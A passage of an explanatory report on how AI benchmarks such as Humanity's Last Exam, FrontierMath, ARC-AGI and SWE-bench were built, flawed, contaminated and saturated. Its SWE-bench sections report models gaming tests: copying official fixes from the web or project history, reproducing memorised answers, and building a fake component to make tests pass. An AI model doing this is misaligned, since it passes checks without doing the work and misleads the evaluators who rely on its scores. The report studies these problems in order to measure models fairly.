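| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every model's score rose, and no model overtook another. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on questions with a new wording or answer, but 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones made up roughly 26% of the total.

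Flaws in the exam also made AI models look more overconfident than they were. Models had to state how sure they were of each answer, and many were confident of answers that the key marked wrong. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

The revised key has its own weaknesses. Zhai's team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new answers may still lean towards those that models tend to produce. Some corrections are also debatable. One question concerned a way to speed up language models in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to work out how much of the draft the second model would accept if the two were identical. The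 original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the two steps use different hardware routines that round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

By August 2026, the best result on the text-only questions was 55.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. If 15% to 26% of the answers are faulty, the noise ceiling is roughly 75% to 85%, so scores could still rise. Even so, Artificial Analysis had moved the full exam to its legacy list by October. It now uses HLE-Diamond, which its *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half test knowledge and half test reasoning, so the two can be scored separately.

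### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, ranging from undergraduate level to ones that would challenge a research specialist. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best of the first models tested solved less than 2% of the problems, which Scientific American took to show that the models "lacked the ability to reason".

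That judgment soon looked too harsh. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24% within weeks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecaster in a survey expected 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. In 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro held the record at 50%, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the benchmark's creators expected saturation in the next year or two. But models had already reached 94% by September, the writer Benjamin Todd reported that October in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

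To set a human baseline for FrontierMath, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT with about forty outstanding mathematics students and specialists. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than all the teams combined, so whether it had reached "human level" depended on which of the two was the baseline. The time limit also favoured the model, since a mathematician might spend days on one of the harder problems.

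The scores had two other possible weaknesses. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI held back some solutions and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material. The format also lets a model get the right answer without being able to prove that it is right. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that short-answer contests require rather different skills from proof-based contests or a mathematician's job.

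### Real ability and its limits

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to contamination, in which test answers leak into training data. Unsolved problems help separate the two, because their answers aren't yet known and so can't have leaked.

Models have now solved such problems. The progress on the Navier–Stokes equations is the best-known case, and computers have checked the proofs line by line. Proofs also address the worry about short answers, because they have to justify every step. Mathematicians are using AI in their ordinary work too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

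A large part of the rise in mathematics scores therefore reflected real ability, and Scientific American's remark about reasoning soon stopped being true. The same evidence doesn't show how much of the rise in subjects such as virology or law was real. It also doesn't rule out contamination for weaker models, which may score well on an old exam without being able to do new research.

Models that do well on exams are not equally good at everything else. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked at which step each part was first used. The top models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI also reported in May that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one GSM8K question, though it is something of a trick question that people get wrong too.

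Epoch AI argues that the usual design for such exams no longer produces useful tests. The questions were text only, easy to mark and short enough for experts to answer in hours, and experts did better than machines. Epoch AI says a useful new test has to give up at least one of these properties. Its FrontierMath Erdős drops the requirement that experts do better than machines. The set contains 68 problems that were all unsolved in August 2026, so there is no human score to reach. A model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check.

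Other tests set professional work instead of questions about it, which makes them harder to mark. One, made by the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, in which a model reads the case documents and writes memos, disclosure schedules and summaries of testimony. Artificial Analysis uses another language model to mark the results against a list of criteria. The tasks are much closer to a lawyer's job than the bar exam was, but the score also depends on how accurately the second model marks legal work.

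## The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a set of puzzles that, unlike exams, require almost no knowledge. People now call the set ARC-AGI-1. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

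Chollet set out the theory behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill, which is only the product of intelligence. Developers can give a program skill at a known task by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by adding more training data. Chollet imagined a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and looks up the most similar one whenever it has to act. With enough situations, it would play well but be no better at learning anything else.

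He proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skill. Without its weights, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

P is what the system knew about the task beforehand, E is what it learned from practice, and D is how far the task differs from what it practised. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs.

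The puzzles approximate the formula by keeping P and E small for everyone. They use no words or symbols and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help.

Chollet did not claim that this was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

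### One puzzle in words

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, the first pair begins with a six-by-six black grid containing six green squares. In the second grid, the two black squares with green on all four sides have become yellow.

The rule that fits every example is to fill in whatever green encloses. In the examples with larger green loops, the whole interior turns yellow, including squares with green on only some sides, so the rule above, which a solver might guess, does not fit. Where a loop has a gap, the inside stays black. The solver then applies the correct rule to a new, larger grid and has to get every square right.

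### ARC-AGI-1 and the price of o3's answers

Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the public puzzles to 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder evaluation puzzles, though nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

Machines did much worse for years. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the foundation to run the contests. Language models grew enormously in the meantime, but GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That year's contest winners reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system trains further on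 each puzzle's examples before answering.

In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, at about $20 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%, which at the same prices would be about $3,400 per puzzle. The foundation later thought the true cost might be nearer $30,000. Chollet said he could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

Cost per task has been part of the published results ever since. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots it beside accuracy because the organization considers intelligence to be solving problems with few resources. Chollet's formula doesn't include money, but reporting cost helps expose brute force, since a system with a large enough budget can generate thousands of candidate answers and keep the most promising. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with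 similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

OpenAI had also trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people solve the puzzles without such practice. Defenders replied that Chollet had published those puzzles for training and that the test puzzles remained secret. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but it was a different model and used far less computing, so its lower score doesn't settle the argument.

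### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape stands for an instruction. An average puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation estimated that the o3 model that had scored 75.7% on the old puzzles would score about 4% on the new ones.

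The foundation tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts, according to IntuitionLabs. It therefore calls the test 100% solvable by humans, but The Decoder reports that the average test-taker scored 60%. A machine that scored 75% would beat the average test-taker but still fail puzzles that some ordinary people can solve.

Scores rose quickly, and costs then fell:

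| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest | NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq, which adds software to existing models | 54% | $30.57 |
| 2026 contest | Fields Model | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

The two middle rows come from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 91.25% score from the results of 4 December. That score won the grand prize for Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Its cost is an upper limit based on the contest's computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. Three other teams passed the 85% threshold.

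### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting, then use that knowledge on later, harder levels.

ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency directly. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

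S = (h / a)²

with a small bonus, up to a limit, for using fewer actions than the person. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished every level. For each level, *h* comes from roughly the median performer among those who completed it. The slogan that humans solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. Someone who failed a level would get nothing for it, and many who finished would be slower than the baseline.

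At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and compress its history, the score tripled.

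The foundation now publishes results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the developer's own system for preserving the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
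| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. But the adapter score seems fairer to compare with human scores, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

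Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it cost much more per game. Its run with the standard harness cost $26,098, and its best run with the adapter cost $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The cheaper run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. Human players received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which is at most about $21 per game.

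### New ability or training for the format

The scores could have risen because models became better at working out unfamiliar rules, or because developers trained models for these particular puzzles and spent more on computing.

More spending explains part of o3's result, since 172 times as much computing added 12 points, but it does not explain the later results. The 2026 contest winner scored twice as high on ARC-AGI-2 as Gemini 3 Deep Think had a year earlier, for less than a hundredth of the cost per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's higher reasoning settings mostly cost less than its lower ones, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

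Training for the format is harder to dismiss. The foundation's researchers believe it happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Computers receive the grids as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, evidently because its training data included a lot of ARC material.

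Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent this kind of preparation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this for millions of puzzles. Few rules in the secret set will then be new to the model. In Chollet's formula, E has become enormous, but the score still looks like evidence of learning from three or four examples. He warned in 2019, long before machines passed his test, that unlimited training data could produce skill in this way.

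Small specialised systems can also solve some ARC puzzles without general ability. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Mithil Vakde describes a small network trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation set after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

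But exposure to the puzzles is not enough for a model to score well. ARC-AGI-1 has been online since 2019, yet language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on it in March 2026. The big gains came with reasoning models, which became much better at programming and mathematics at about the same time. So the higher scores reflected a real change, even if they exaggerated its size.

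The best way to separate the two explanations would be to train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and test both with the same computing budget. Only a developer could do this, and none has published such a comparison for a leading model. Outsiders can renumber the colours or present the same rules in another form, which should hardly change the score of a model that has the general ability. They can also write a new kind of test that requires similar abilities and give it to models before anyone has had time to prepare.

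The release of ARC-AGI-3 came close to that last experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 and 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's games a month later. The drop is weaker evidence of training for the format than it looks, because the games also require exploration and memory, the scoring severely punishes wasted moves, and the harness was holding models back. A low score is also poor evidence of what a model could learn if the model was not retaining its own reasoning.

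Astra's result is the best evidence so far of real ability. The private games deliberately use different mechanics from the 25 public ones, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with earlier versions. Astra also wrote compact notes on each game's rules and used them to plan. But OpenAI had more than five months to prepare between the games' release and Astra's, and outsiders don't know whether it trained Astra on imitations of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds the result impressive and welcomes the explicit models of the games' rules, but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

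Some of the contest systems depend more on their designers' ideas. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. His software has the model test its hypotheses in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas, which is a sensible way to learn but one that a person devised. Such help can also work on one game and fail on another. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

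### What Chollet thinks a solved version shows

In 2019, Chollet thought a program that solved the puzzles as well as people do would let users teach a computer a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. When o3 arrived, he called it a breakthrough but said that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

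On this view, a solved version shows that one gap has closed. The foundation says that the first two versions marked the arrival of AI reasoning, and that the series is meant to measure whatever gap remains. It did not claim that Astra was AGI, although the model scored nearly the maximum.

Under this position, no single version can prove that AGI has arrived. Chollet stated his criterion in 2024, before machines had beaten the second or third version, so he was not moving the goalposts in response to those results. The criterion can also be met, because designers might run out of such tasks, and they do seem to be finding them harder to create. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a machine scored above 75%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

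The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. Most people don't find that easy either, so a low score won't be evidence of the gap Chollet described unless the designers can find forms of invention that ordinary people manage easily.

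## SWE-bench and the repair of real software

Chollet kept his puzzles far from anything people learn at school or do for a living. SWE-bench instead gives models a job that programmers do every day, fixing faults in software that other people use.

### A real fault and hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. A user who finds a fault describes it in a post called an issue. Somebody then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, often with new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that had resolved an issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

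The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group already passes and should still pass afterward, which is evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmer's fix changed 33 of them.

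SWE-bench tested models on real professional work instead of exam questions meant to stand in for it. A model could solve each problem in its own way, and no judge had to assess the result. Jimenez and colleagues also expected a steady supply of new issues to protect the test from contamination. They found little difference for most models between scores on issues from before and after 2023, but this was weak evidence against contamination because the models solved so few tasks from either period. The best model in the main results, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

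### Choosing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user of a machine-learning library reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a warning with particular wording that the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them rated each task separately, and a serious objection from any one removed it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, 68.3% failed the screening, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty,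 as they should if the screening had removed impossible ones.

Developers soon reported Verified scores with every major model. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were still flawed.

### The function name that nobody mentioned

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the task didn't specify. In another 26, they checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.

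One of the 49 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. It includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of data a variable holds. Given the line

`def __init__(self, a: str = None)`

the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

Suppose a model changes pyreverse to read the hints, puts the new code in a function called `read_hint`, and gets the right diagram. The original fix put similar code in a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports at the top. The model's code has no function of that name, so the import fails and none of the file's tests run. The benchmark records a failure, although the user who raised the issue would have been satisfied.

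A model could avoid this by guessing the name or by having memorized it from pylint's public code. Faulty tests can therefore reward contamination. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

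OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. All three reproduced an official fix or details of a task's text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced most of a task's description and the fix from the task's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI gave examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorized.

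The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. If the other 362 are all sound, 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, are faulty, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate. A system that failed every faulty task and solved all the others would score 83.6%. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least 51 of the faulty tasks.

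Anthropic had another Claude model compare each patch with the official fix to look for memorised answers. When it removed the suspicious tasks, Mythos Preview kept a large lead over earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. This is reasonable evidence about the lead, but it doesn't establish how much of the 93.9% came from memory. Anthropic says the pattern of scores is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

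### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test that Scale AI had designed to avoid the older one's problems and released in 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Deng, Da and colleagues noted that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks needed changes to only one or two lines, whereas the official fixes in Pro average 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, they took the public tasks from projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code, and bought private code from startups for another set. They also gave each task written requirements and, where relevant, the function names that the tests expected, which should have prevented failures like the pylint one.

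The best model in the paper solved 43.6% of the 731 public tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of them but only 15.7% of the tasks based on private code, either because that code was harder or because the model had seen some of the public code.

Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In this second audit, published in July 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its software environment and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each of the 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter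 had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to these counts.

The faults were of four main kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Working solutions fail over details the task never specified | Too low |
| Underspecified task | The description omits something the tests require | Too low |
| Misleading task | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
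| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | Too high |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading task. The description called for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

### How scores can exceed 70%

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score 80.3% only by passing some of the broken ones. That score means about 587 solved tasks, and the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they called broken.

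Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and a model can pass such tasks with a partial fix. But at least 36 passes were on tasks with a different main fault. A model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement correctly, especially if it follows the habits of the surrounding code. It may also remember the official fix or look it up.

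*SWE-ABS* (2026) measured the effect of weak tests on SWE-bench Verified by strengthening the tests and applying them to patches from 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026), and all 30 systems changed rank (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026). However, some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Before the main experiment, the researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because the tests were tied to details of the official fix.

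Models can look up the answer because the faults in these projects were repaired long ago and the repairs are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report by the AI coding company Cursor, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the model found the official fix on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which included changes made after the date of the task. By the auditor's count, 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix.

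Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again:

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answer in about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't do so, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without help. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, which suggests that some of the apparent progress from one model to the next came from better searching. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but its own model had the largest drop in the study.

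Engineers also look for existing fixes, and Jain accepts that web access is a fair part of some tests. But a new fault has no published fix, so a model's success at finding old fixes is weak evidence that it could write a new one.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same loopholes. It also shows how much the harness affects scores. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a basic harness and 50.7% with OpenAI's own.

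### OpenAI's interest and Scale AI's repairs

OpenAI was auditing tests on which its own models compete, and it stood to gain from the decline of SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, had scored 31 on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis' coding index. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in June because models could copy solutions from project histories. GPT-5.5's overall score then rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Opus 4.8. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July, the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

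This is a good reason to check OpenAI's findings, but others have largely confirmed them. Artificial Analysis had dropped the test before OpenAI did. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) separately audited the 731 tasks, also using a language model, and found only 461 of acceptable quality.

Scale AI's own review found even more to fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, so about two-thirds of the benchmark changed. However, 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop a script from running unrelated tests, so the total doesn't show that two-thirds of the benchmark was broken in OpenAI's sense. In 141 cases, though, the main problem was a requirement that the task hadn't stated.

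When the team rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original or the official fix had to solve the task from the new text. Faults in some of the original instructions had hidden what the systems could do. Of 27 rewritten instructions that the team examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every system had failed before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

The researchers also blocked internet access, removed the project history and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the software. They needed the fresh copy because some models, unable to download a missing component, had made a fake one outside their patch to pass the tests.

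On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. Since it couldn't look up the fixes, most of the rise in scores since 2023 probably reflects real skill at this kind of repair. Dan and colleagues concede that their precautions don't prevent a model from reproducing fixes from its training data. The best systems have also saturated the benchmark again, although a harder subset of 51 tasks still separates the weaker ones.

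### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had used, and accepted only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the fault.

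METR also had the maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix. This fits poorly with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult tasks, and 27 issues are too few to settle the matter.

METR does not consider the rejections proof of a basic limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a reviewer objects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The tasks were also small. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 judged that fewer than 10% of them would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

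## What studies of many benchmarks at once have found

ImageNet, MMLU and SWE-bench are famous partly because many people used them, so their histories may not be typical. Several research groups have studied dozens, hundreds or thousands of benchmarks together to find out how long benchmarks stay useful and whether they measure what their makers say they measure.

### How earlier benchmarks aged

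*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gathered results from 2008 to 2021 for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Use was also uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

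Ott's team then took the benchmarks with at least five record scores over at least a year, and had a program group the record curves by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

The last group shows that a flat curve may not be a permanent limit. Missing data may explain some of the flat stretches, since Ott and colleagues estimated that the website had only about a third of all record results.

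The middle group includes tests whose curves flattened for different reasons. Machines may already get nearly everything right, methods may have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest in the test.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. A benchmark is stagnant when nobody can reliably tell the best models apart by their scores, and saturated when those scores are also close to the ceiling. A better method can end stagnation. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel give the example of ARC-AGI-1, where scores stayed low for years before rising sharply.

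Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, R is the gap measured in standard errors, and m is the number of questions that the formula counts. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high when the index is 0.7 or more and very high when it is 0.9 or more.

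Normally m would be the number of questions in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root by default, because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise get extremely small standard errors. A test with 500 questions therefore counts as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth best 88%:

| Questions counted | SE | R | Index | Label |
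|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 (the default) | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.96 | Very high |
| 500 (all of them) | 0.020 | 1.01 | 0.36 | Moderate |

The same two scores get very different labels depending on how many of a benchmark's questions the index counts. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using every question, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept their label. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing two benchmarks but poor for counting how many are saturated.

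The labels don't fit the usual test of statistical significance either. Even with all 500 questions counted, the gap between 90% and 88% is about one standard error. The usual test requires 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. A benchmark with "moderate" saturation may therefore be unable to separate its top models.

The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the true ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at it. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly to prevent contamination, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. This looks like stagnation by the paper's definitions.

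### What did and did not predict saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the reports major developers publish with new models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the benchmarks, with 14 rated very high.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together.

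The other was size, with larger tests less saturated. This result comes partly from the formula, which gives top scores of 90% and 88% an index of 0.96 on a test of 500 questions but 0.63 on one of 50,000. A larger sample of questions makes small differences in scores easier to detect, however developers behave.

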